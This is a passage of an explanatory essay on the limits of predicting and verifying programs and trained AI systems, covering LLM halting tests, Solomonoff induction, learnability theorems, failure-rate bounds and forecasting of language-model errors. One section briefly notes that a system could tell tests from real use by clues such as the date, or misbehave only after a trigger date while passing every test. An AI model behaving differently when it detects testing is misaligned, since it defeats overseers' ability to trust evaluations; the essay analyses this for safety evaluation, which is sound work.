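Irreducibility does not prevent predicting a single run of a program if there is time to run a copy. It matters more for verifying a program's behaviour on all inputs, because there are too many to try. A shortcut does not always settle the question either. The rules that the Gemini system proved let researchers skip many steps at a time when simulating the 11 machines, so those machines are at least partly reducible, but nobody knows whether they halt.

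### Language models as halting testers

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models can tell whether ordinary software halts. It used 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, a competition for software verification tools. About two-thirds of the programs halt on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one input. The median program was about 6,000 tokens long.

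For each program, a model had to answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". With a verdict of non-termination it also had to supply a *witness*, a graph of program states with a cycle that the program can follow forever. A separate verification tool checked the witness. The competition's scoring punishes errors heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly says that the program terminates | +2 |
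| Correctly says that it does not, with a valid witness | +1 |
| Correctly says that it does not, with an invalid witness | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 |
| Wrongly says that it does not terminate | −16 |
| Wrongly says that it terminates | −32 |

Under these rules, an answer of "terminates" pays off on average only if it has more than a 94 per cent chance of being right. If all tasks counted equally, a perfect set of answers would earn 3,855 points and a completely wrong one would lose 50,064. (The official score gives equal weight to four categories of program, so the perfect total is only a guide.)

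Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers from each model for every program. In their main test, they drew ten of these at random, accepted a verdict only if all the definite answers among the ten agreed, and otherwise recorded "unknown". They repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the scores.

| Model | Mean score | No agreement | Valid witnesses among correct non-termination verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
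| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 8% | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 22% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 23% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 30% | 27.3% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the competition, behind the specialised tool PROTON. CWM, a model that Meta built for research on code, was just behind UAutomizer, the tool that actually came second. GPT-4o, the only model that did not reason at length before answering, did far worse. The comparison is imperfect because the tools ran on ordinary processors for at most 15 minutes per task, whereas the models used more expensive hardware and gave many answers to each question.

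Abstention greatly improved the weaker models' scores. With single answers, Qwen3-32B scored 225 and GPT-4o scored −5,145. GPT-5 gained least because its answers rarely disagreed. Requiring unanimity reduces errors but does not eliminate them, because a model can make the same mistake ten times.

The low share of valid witnesses shows that the models often recognised an endless run without being able to prove it. Most of the rejected witnesses had the right format but described a path that the program could not follow. The format itself may be part of the difficulty. For 40 short programs, Sultan and colleagues also asked some of the models for a formula describing every input that leads to an endless run, such as "x is negative and y is zero". Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the formula right at the first attempt 87 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the usual kind of witness. On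 40 programs whose conditions involved products and squares, its formulas were right 77 per cent of the time. The test required no proof for a verdict of termination, although wrongly trusting that verdict is the more dangerous mistake.

All the models did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once. Changing the names of functions and variables made no difference, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised the answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and models have since become much better at programming, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do.

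Turing's theorem does not rule out such scores, because the models may abstain or be wrong. Sultan and colleagues note that language models do worse than conventional solvers on some decidable problems, such as satisfiability. They suggest this may be partly because the tests for those problems are largely synthetic, while SV-COMP's programs come from many contributors and are closer to ordinary software.

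Most of these programs were also written by people, who usually intend a loop to end and make the reason visible in the code. A typical loop counts up to a limit or works through a list, and a model that has read a lot of code can recognise the pattern. The weights of a trained network contain no such loops or variable names. The experiment is therefore evidence that a learned program can predict human-written ones, but not direct evidence of how predictable learned programs are.

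## Can a predictor that learns from data succeed where fixed algorithms fail?

The language models that judged whether C programs halted had finished training before the test. A predictor could instead keep learning from its mistakes. In the halting proof, the program D always does the opposite of what a fixed predictor H predicts. One might hope that a learner would detect this pattern after a few errors and adapt.

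Theorists usually study this question with a sequence of bits that appear one at a time. Before each bit, the predictor receives all the earlier ones and assigns a probability that the next bit is 1. It succeeds if the probability it assigns to the actual next bit approaches 1. A sequence is computable if some program prints it bit by bit forever, and an ideal learner would succeed on every computable sequence.

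### Putnam's argument against Carnap

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to develop an inductive logic, a formal method for deciding how strongly evidence supports a prediction. As Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. He proved that no method can meet both conditions.

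Let p be any computable predictor, and write p(1 | x) for the probability it gives to a 1 after the bits x. The following program prints a sequence on which p fails:

```
x = empty sequence
repeat forever:
    if p(1 | x) < 1/2:  append 1 to x
    otherwise:          append 0 to x
```

For any computable predictor p, there is a sequence in which each bit is the one p gives the lower probability, or 0 if p gives both bits equal probability. The sequence is computable because p is, yet p never gives the actual next bit a probability above ½.

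These sequences can be very simple. For a predictor that always answers ½, the program prints 0000…, an example from Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. We can also try a predictor that learns. Laplace's rule of succession, one of the methods Carnap studied, estimates the probability of a 1 after n bits as

(number of 1s so far + 1) / (n + 2)

The estimate starts at ½, so the first bit is 0. The estimate then falls to ⅓, so the second bit is 1, which brings it back to ½. The sequence continues 010101… forever, and Laplace's rule never predicts the alternation because it uses only the counts of 0s and 1s and ignores their order.

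A better learner would detect this pattern, but it would fail on a different sequence. The proof doesn't depend on how p uses the earlier bits. The predictor could retrain a neural network after every bit, or switch methods whenever the current one does badly, but these steps are part of p, so the program above runs them too. A learner is a fixed algorithm with a growing input, so it has no advantage over H.

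Randomising the predictor doesn't help either. Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a program can simulate a randomised predictor, estimate its probabilities, and output the bit the predictor is less likely to predict.

As with halting, each predictor p has a sequence on which it fails but which other predictors can easily predict. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), a predictor that succeeds on this sequence needs only about as much computing time as p. But a sequence that contradicts p at every step is unlikely to arise by accident, because it would normally require a source that contains a copy of p or reacts to p's forecasts.

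### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that does succeed on every computable sequence. It considers all programs at once and gives each program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. (In the programming language used here, no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1.) Let M(x) be the total weight of the programs whose output starts with x. The predicted probability of a 1 is then

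M(x1) / M(x)

where x1 means x followed by a 1. Each new bit eliminates the programs that would have printed the other one.

If the shortest program that generates a sequence has N bits, Solomonoff's predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of ½ or less at most N times, even if the sequence never ends. That program is never eliminated, so M(x) is always at least 2^(−N). M(x) is also at most the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the bits that appeared. Each such mistake at least halves this product, so more than N mistakes would bring M(x) below 2^(−N). A similar limit holds for sequences from computable random processes, such as biased coins.

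Putnam's argument implies that this predictor is not computable. To find M(x), we would have to know which programs eventually print x and which run forever without printing it, and no algorithm can determine this in every case.

We can still approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that prints x. The predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such numbers, M(x1) and M(x), and the ratio can move up or down as both estimates rise. The predictions are only *limit-computable*, meaning that an algorithm's guesses approach the right value, but there is no general way to tell when they are close.

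Sterkenburg gives another diagonal argument, which only requires that the predictor's probabilities can be approximated from below. We print 1s until the rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passes ½, then print a 0 and start again. The estimate must pass ½ each time, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable and the predictor would have to learn it. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives the next bit a probability below ½ infinitely often, although it was supposed to succeed on every computable sequence.

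Sterkenburg shows that the original proof can be repeated for limit-computable predictors, so none of them succeeds on every limit-computable sequence. Some of them do at least as well as every computable predictor, apart from a fixed initial loss, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* treats them as forms of universal induction. But anyone who uses such a predictor has to stop refining its guess at some point and act on it. If an algorithm decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method, and that it is more useful to ask which assumptions a given learner makes and when they are appropriate.

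### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's predictor also depends on the programming language. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. But a language could be designed to make the second program shorter. After ten zeros, predictors based on the two languages might therefore give different predictions for the next bit.

Supporters rightly answer that the predictors for any two universal languages almost certainly come to agree as data accumulate, because each gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. They answer the complaint that nobody can compute the predictions by proposing a computable approximation, such as one that limits how long each program may run.

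Neth argues that these two answers do not work together. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give it a positive probability. The two are then no longer guaranteed to agree eventually. In an extreme case, one predictor always gives probability ½ to the next bit being 0, and another always gives it probability 1. After any number of zeros, the first still gives probability zero to the zeros continuing forever, while the second gives this probability 1.

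We could restore agreement by accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But we would then be assuming in advance that those computable sequences never occur, and Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid such assumptions. Neth's argument shows only that agreement between sensible approximations isn't guaranteed, so they may still agree in practice.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

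A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors in predicting it. No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, so we might settle for one that learns all the simple ones. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself be at least about n bits long.

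The proof works as it did for the length of a halting tester. The program that contradicts p is only a constant number of bits longer than p, so p fails on a sequence only slightly more complex than itself. Like a halting tester, a predictor can come close to this limit. It does so by containing the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever.

Some complex sequences are easy to learn. A predictor that always answers 0 eventually succeeds on a million random bits followed by endless zeros. Learning *all* the sequences up to a given complexity is difficult, and observing the sequence for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already allows unlimited observation. The predictor has to contain the extra information beforehand. For a language model, this would include whatever it learned from its training data.

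The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem, because the sequences that require a long predictor are very slow to compute. Legg also describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose n-th bit some program can print in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Before predicting the next bit, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and follows the first one, in a fixed order, that matches the data so far. Almost any sequence that people could generate falls within this limit, but after only 50 bits the predictor would need about 5 × 10³⁰ steps for one prediction.

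A fast general predictor would therefore need a shortcut. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that efficient prediction would be possible if we could feasibly estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string *within a time limit*. Most cryptographers expect such estimation to be infeasible, because encryption relies on short secret keys that quickly generate random-looking sequences. These sequences would be hard to predict even though nobody designed them to contradict a particular predictor.

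Legg's last theorem states that in any consistent formal system, there is a value of n beyond which no one can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs and print the first such predictor it found. That predictor would then have a description not much longer than n written in digits, but it must have a complexity of about n bits. Legg estimates that this limit is reached when n is roughly 1,000, and infers that developing very general predictors must become mainly experimental.

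### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on the outputs of random programs. A network that minimises its average prediction loss on this data has to predict like a mixture of all the programs, with each weighted by how often it occurs and how well it fits the sequence so far. With unlimited programs, running time and network capacity, the result would be Solomonoff's predictor.

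The experiment used a programming language with seven instructions. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols. These limits make the ideal predictor for the training data computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. All the architectures did better than a reference score based on the lengths of the programs that generated the data, although this reference was loose. In a separate test on simpler random sources, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM (a type of recurrent network) matched the best possible predictor, which is known for those sources.

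Training on random programs also made transformers slightly more accurate on a set of 15 algorithmic problems, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But they did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, which a universal predictor should have handled. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's method. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the ideal version of this kind of training, in which the learner must also work out which universal machine produced the data, and finds it just as incomputable.

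Real training never reaches the minimum loss exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated what happens if a predictor's total loss is η bits above the minimum. Averaged over the sources in the training mixture, its extra prediction error (the sum of its squared errors) is at most about 0.7η. In a single source with weight w, however, the extra error can be as large as roughly

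η / w

For a source of complexity K, this is proportional to η · 2ᴷ, so it grows exponentially with complexity.

Their construction is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose that one sequence in a billion begins with a certain string, and that a predictor is perfect except that it guesses blindly for ten million bits after this string. Each blind guess costs at most one bit of loss, so the average loss rises by at most

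10⁷ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.01 bits

The flaw barely changes the loss, but a user whose data begin with that string gets ten million guesses. This shows that such failures can occur at low loss, but not that gradient descent produces them. Li and Teng also prove that a remedy works for types of data that developers know to be important. If those data make up a share λ of the training mixture, the extra error on them is at most about log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare they were originally.

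### What an algorithm can learn

Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which learning from data is guaranteed to succeed. A learner sees examples labelled 0 or 1 and has to find a rule for labelling new ones. Its error rate is compared with that of the best rule in a fixed set, the *hypothesis class*. The class is PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if there is some learner that, for any ε and δ above zero, gets within ε of the best rule's error rate with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough examples. The same number of examples must suffice for every distribution they could be drawn from.

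A class of rules is PAC learnable if and only if its *VC dimension* is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, take the rules of the form "label every number below k with 1 and the rest with 0". They can give any single number either label, but none of them labels the larger of two numbers 1 and the smaller 0, so the VC dimension is 1.

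The standard definition allows the learner to be any function, even one that no algorithm computes. In 2020 Sushant Agarwal and colleagues introduced *computable PAC learning*, which requires the learner to be an algorithm, and found classes that are learnable only in the standard sense. In one of them, rule i labels the number 2i with a 1, and also 2i + 1 if program i halts on its own number. It labels every other number 0. If all the examples are copies of 2i with the label 1, a learner that must answer with a rule from the class has to choose rule i. Applying that rule to 2i + 1 would then show whether program i halts on its own number, which no algorithm can determine for every i.

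A learner avoids this problem if it may answer with a rule outside the class, such as one that gives a 1 only to numbers it has seen labelled 1. In *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners*, Sterkenburg (2022) proved that this freedom is not always enough. In the class he considered, rule s gives program x a 1 if x halts on its own number within s steps. Raising s can only turn 0s into 1s, in a fixed order, so the VC dimension is 1.

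His proof is another diagonal argument. A learning algorithm for this class would provide a method B that, for some large enough n, takes any n programs and labels them in a way that no rule in the class matches. By Kleene's theorem, we can write n programs that each run B on the whole group and halt only if B labels that program 1. Once s is large enough, rule s matches B's labels exactly, which contradicts the definition of B. So no algorithm can learn this class, even though the data contain enough information to learn it.

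### Can we tell in advance whether learning will succeed?

Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, showed that no algorithm can decide, for every computable hypothesis class, whether the class is PAC learnable. For each Turing machine M started on an empty tape, Caro defines a class of rules that label numbers 0 or 1, with only finitely many 1s per rule. A rule can give the number n either label if M is still running after n steps, but must label it 0 otherwise. If M halts after K steps, the class has VC dimension K and is learnable. If M never halts, the VC dimension is infinite and the class is not learnable. An algorithm that decided learnability would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

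A learnable class may still need too many examples to be learned in practice. If M runs for a trillion steps before it halts, the class is learnable but needs at least on the order of a trillion examples.

Sterkenburg derived a more general result from Rice's theorem. It concerns the classes of rules that a program can list by choosing from some listable collection. If some of these classes are learnable under a given definition and others are not, no algorithm can decide which are learnable. For the usual definitions, there are also infinitely many classes that the standard axioms of set theory can prove neither learnable nor unlearnable, assuming that what these axioms prove about whole numbers is true. Caro gives a concrete example, a class that is learnable if and only if the axioms are consistent.

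A similar result holds for underfitting, where a learner fails to capture the patterns in its training data. *Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms*, by Sehra, Flores and Montañez, describes a learner that starts with a model that always outputs 0, then simulates a Turing machine. If the machine halts, the learner memorises its only training example. Otherwise, it never improves. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for all learners and datasets whether the learner will underfit forever.

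None of these results makes the outcome of one bounded training run undecidable. Caro's and Sterkenburg's theorems are about infinitely many hypothesis classes, and most of the classes that cause the difficulty contain infinitely many rules. A network with a fixed architecture and b bits of weights can compute at most 2ᵇ different functions. Labelling d inputs in every possible way takes 2ᵈ functions, so the network's VC dimension is at most b. The class of functions it can compute is therefore always PAC learnable, although for a network with billions of weights the bound on VC dimension is far too loose to explain why training works as well as it does.

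The underfitting theorem depends on unlimited training time. If the learner must stop after a million updates, and each update takes a limited number of steps, we can run it and measure how well the final model fits the data. Sehra and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out exact answers for restricted learners, such as those with fixed capacity.

Running the training does not reveal in advance whether it will succeed, and the diagonal argument about deadlines shows that no method can determine this much sooner for every possible training program. Developers who want to know beforehand whether an expensive run will succeed must rely on regularities in the kind of training they do, such as how the loss fell in smaller runs.

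## What do tests of a trained system reveal about its untested behaviour?

Developers can test a trained network on only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, so they have to infer how it behaves on the rest. How well they can infer this depends on whether they want to know a failure rate or the response to one particular input, and on how closely the new inputs resemble the tested ones.

### Estimating a failure rate

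Testers can estimate a system's average failure rate without solving the halting problem if they draw inputs at random and stop each run after at most T steps, because they can then count the failures. They can count a run that reaches the limit as a failure or put it in a separate category. They never learn what the system would have done after step T, but this doesn't matter if the deployed system has the same limit.

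Suppose that n tests produce no failures at all, and let p be the true failure rate. If the tests are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, we set the probability equal to 5 per cent and take natural logarithms:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n tests without a failure, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons for any n above 30. An operation that has caused no complications in 100 patients may still have a complication rate of 3 per cent.

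The 95 per cent describes the reliability of the method. If the true failure rate is above 3/n, all n tests will succeed less than 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent is not the probability that a particular system is safe, which also depends on how likely failures seemed before the tests.

To show that a system fails at most once in a million runs, we need three million tests without a failure. One million are not enough, because a system that fails at exactly this rate has a 37 per cent chance of passing them all. If exactly one test fails, we need about 4.7 million tests in total.

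This calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights or the number of possible inputs. Three million tests are quick to run on the bank's loan network, but for an AI agent that needs an hour per test they would take about 340 years of running time. A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high, because a system used a billion times a day would fail a thousand times a day. In general, it takes about 3N tests to show that N future uses will produce at most one failure on average.

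The result is also much weaker than verification on all inputs. If all 10³⁰ possible loan applications were equally likely, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 10²⁴ wrong outcomes. More tests lower the limit on the failure rate but never bring it to zero. Agarwal's theorem about evidence describes this gap. Some methods use the system's weights to estimate rare failures from fewer runs.

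### What the bound assumes

The 3/n bound requires test inputs that are independent and follow the same distribution as the inputs in use. The system must also behave the same way in testing as in use, and testers must be able to recognise failures.

Tests can easily fail to be independent. If testers write 300 prompts and generate 10,000 variants of each, they have three million tests, but variants of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, these tests are equivalent to 300 independent ones, and the bound is 1 per cent rather than one in a million. A similar problem arises if developers reuse the same tests and retrain the system after every failure until it passes, because the final result no longer comes from fresh random inputs.

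The distribution of inputs changes when a product reaches new users, and attackers do not choose inputs at random. If only one input in a billion triggers a failure, the failure hardly matters in ordinary use, but anyone who finds that input can send it repeatedly.

A system may also receive clues that distinguish tests from real use, such as the date or obviously invented names. A program that misbehaves only after 1 January 2030 will pass any number of tests before then. The bound still holds for the test conditions but gives no information about behaviour outside them.

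### Turing's Manchester program

Even an accurate failure rate may help little in predicting a single run. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing argued that laws of behaviour might exist even if observation never revealed them. His example was a program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, it gave another in reply within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number, and suggested that even a thousand years of observation would not be enough.

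At two seconds per reply, an observer could collect about 16 billion replies in a thousand years, or one for every 630,000 possible inputs. The observer could still estimate the share of odd replies to within about three percentage points by testing a thousand random inputs, but this would not show whether the next reply will be odd.

Turing gave no proof and did not publish the program. In *Turing's Wager?*, Copeland and Proudfoot (2023) examine how it most likely worked and note that such a program would have uses in cryptography.

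Finding the right program is difficult even though a few replies would probably contain enough information to identify it. If each unit of storage held one bit, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible programs. A program with unrelated replies has only one chance in 10¹⁶ of matching any given reply of Turing's, so twenty replies would probably eliminate every program that does not behave almost exactly like his. But the observer would still have to search 10³⁰¹ candidates to find the right one.

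### Pseudorandom functions

Cryptographers later made this idea exact with the *pseudorandom function*, a family of functions F_k, one for each secret key k of m bits. Anyone who has the key can compute F_k(x) quickly. An observer without the key may choose inputs and see the outputs, but any efficient method for telling F_k from a function whose outputs come from coin tosses beats guessing by at most an amount that shrinks faster than every power of 1/m.

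It follows that no efficient observer can predict F_k's outputs on untried inputs noticeably better than chance. If coin tosses determined the outputs, earlier outputs would provide no information about the next, so nobody could guess any of its bits correctly more than half the time. An observer who did noticeably better on F_k could therefore distinguish it from a function whose outputs come from coin tosses.

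In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build such functions from a pseudorandom generator G. This is an algorithm that stretches a random string of m bits into 2m bits that no efficient method can tell from random ones. Let G₀(s) be the left half of the output for a string s, and G₁(s) the right half. The bits of the input x then determine which half to keep at each step. For the input 101, we start with the key and keep the right half, then the left half, then the right half:

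F_k(101) = G₁(G₀(G₁(k)))

The function takes only 100 steps to process a 100-bit input, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ such inputs, and its outputs look random on all of them.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for typical inputs. A proof that they exist would also show that P ≠ NP. In practice, cryptographers rely on functions that have resisted many attempts to break them.

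### Networks that are hard to learn from examples

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that some simple kinds of program are hard to learn from random examples, again under unproved assumptions. One of their constructions uses RSA, a common method of encryption. Its public key consists of an exponent, here 3, and a number N that is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt x, we compute

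y = x³ mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The learner sees encrypted numbers y, each with the label 1 if the original x was odd and 0 if it was even. It then has to label new values of y.

If N is 33, for example, 5 becomes 26 and 8 becomes 17, so the label of 26 is 1 and the label of 17 is 0. The secret exponent for this N is 7, and we can use it to label 2. Since 2⁷ mod 33 is 29, which is odd, the label is 1. For an N with hundreds of digits, cryptographers believe that nobody can feasibly find the secret exponent or recover x without it.

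A learner that labelled new values noticeably better than chance would provide a way to break RSA. Anyone with the public key can produce more examples by encrypting numbers of their own choice, so the examples contain no secret information. The labels are easy to compute with the secret exponent, and a network with a small fixed number of layers can compute them if each input also includes certain powers of the encrypted number y. So if RSA is secure, no efficient method can learn every such network from its inputs and outputs. A large quantum computer could break RSA, so this version of the result does not apply to learners that have one.

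The theorem also limits what training can produce. Gradient descent is an efficient learning algorithm, so it should not find the secret rule from labelled examples either. If a network learned its task from examples, a second network could probably learn much the same task from the first one's outputs. This is only a plausibility argument, and it does not imply that the second network would predict the first one's mistakes. It also does not cover a language model that carries out an encryption method using instructions and a key in its prompt.

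### Behaviour in a changed environment

An observer with unlimited computing power could identify Turing's program or find the secret key, but a change of environment can create a problem that no amount of computation solves. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that chooses the decision with the best expected result according to its own model of causes and effects. An observer knows the agent's goal and has unlimited data about the results of every decision in one environment. The agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model predicts those results correctly. The observer wants to predict what the agent will do after a change that fixes some variable at a new value.

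Their example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Blood pressure, Z, is 1 for some types and 0 for others. The system might later treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 whatever their type. The table shows two models the system could have. Each pair of numbers gives the results of treatments 0 and 1, in that order, where 1 means a good result.

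| Patient type | Z without the drug | Without the drug, both models | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the drug, the models agree and the system prefers treatment 1. With the drug, it prefers treatment 1 under model A and treatment 0 under model B. The models differ only for types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never 1 in the original environment, so no data from that environment can show which model the system has.

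The theorem states exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In the worst case for a decision a, every patient whose Z was never 1 would do badly with a and well with the alternative b. The observer can therefore be sure that the agent will not choose b only if a is still better in this case. For results that are either good or bad, and when the agent has no further information about each patient, this means that some a must satisfy

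P_a(good result and Z = 1) + P_b(bad result and Z = 1) > 1

where P_a and P_b are the probabilities in the original environment under each decision. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for ruling out treatment 0, and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 for ruling out treatment 1, so the observer can rule out neither.

If the treatment does not affect Z, neither probability can exceed the share of patients with Z = 1. The observer can then rule out a decision only if the new condition already held for more than half of the original patients. Suppose it held for 90 per cent, and that among them treatment 1 worked for 80 per cent and treatment 0 failed for 70 per cent. The sum is 0.72 + 0.63 = 1.35, which exceeds 1, so the system will not choose treatment 0.

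Data from several environments can make more decisions predictable. But if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, its earlier behaviour does not rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the agent's probabilities may be slightly wrong, or if its real goal is only closely related to the one the observer measures, some prediction is still possible, but within wider limits. If the relation between the two goals is unknown, no prediction is possible.

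The theorem allows every causal model that fits the data, however contrived. Training may make some of these models more likely than others, so an observer may predict better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

### Predicting a language model's errors

Several groups have tested how well a separate model can predict a language model's behaviour on new inputs. A common measure is AUROC. If we randomly pick one question that the language model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong, AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives the first question a higher chance of being answered correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

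Simple predictors do poorly. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained predictors for 41 language models on numerical summaries of the words in each question. Most scored close to 0.5 on new questions from the same benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and the best reached about 0.7. Predictions for a different benchmark were even less useful.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, got better results by describing what each question demands. A language model rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. A further rating measured how hard the answer was to guess. For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, to predict from these ratings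 whether the model would answer correctly. They compared it with a random forest that used summaries of the words and with a language model trained to predict success from the full question. The table gives average AUROC scores, weighted towards the more accurate language models.

| Predictor's input | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the question's demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
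| Full question, read by a language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Summary of the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, predicting success from the full question worked as well as using the ratings, but its advantage over guessing shrank more on new benchmarks, where the word summaries did slightly worse than guessing. Success was also harder to predict for models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. The ratings method's score for o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while its score for GPT-4o fell from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the training data and expect more varied questions to reduce it.

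These scores measure how well a predictor separates common successes from common errors. They are a poor guide to very rare failures, because predictors need to learn from recorded failures. If a system fails once in a million runs, three million tests will produce only about three examples.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a forecaster to predict how stable a reasoning model's answers are. The forecaster reads one run of the model, including the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. One version estimates how often the model would repeat its answer if it ran again. Another estimates how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. To create the training data, they ran the model ten times on each prompt and on each shortened version. The forecaster starts as a copy of the model it predicts, so building it requires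 that model's weights.

The scores here are rank correlations, which are 1 if the forecasts put all cases in the right order and about 0 if they are random. On new examples from three familiar datasets, the forecaster for OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, scored 0.568 for repeated answers and 0.723 for the effect of removing parts of the prompt. A similar forecaster for Qwen3.5-2B scored 0.740 for repeated answers, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.224 and 0.267 after reading the same runs. Without the reasoning text, the OLMo forecaster's score fell to 0.316 for repeated answers but only to 0.714 for removed parts.

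Levy and colleagues also trained forecasters on two of the datasets and tested them on the third. They then trained the forecasters further on the third dataset, for up to about 600 steps, and tested them on it again.

| Dataset left out | Repeated answers, before | Repeated answers, after | Removed parts, before | Removed parts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS (factual claims) | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.368 | 0.641 |
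| RuleTaker (logic) | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.661 |
| TreeCut (mathematics) | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.650 | 0.846 |

Before further training, forecasts of repeated answers were little better than random on the logic and mathematics problems. The effect of removing parts of the prompt was easier to predict on unfamiliar data. Further training improved every score, but it requires running the model on the new kind of problem.

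## Can studying the weights or the training run predict more than testing?

Developers can examine every weight in a network as well as its outputs, and they can record how training produced the weights. Verification tools use the weights to prove that small networks obey a rule on every input, but they cannot yet handle large language models. A more modest goal is to estimate how often a network fails, without a proof but more accurately than testing could with the same amount of computation.

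The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a research programme with this goal. The center, known as ARC, works on the theory of AI safety. Its opening example is a detector that labels a network's output catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once. On random inputs, each condition holds one time in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

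10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

and random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can instead make a rough estimate of each probability from a million runs and multiply the results. This takes only three million runs.

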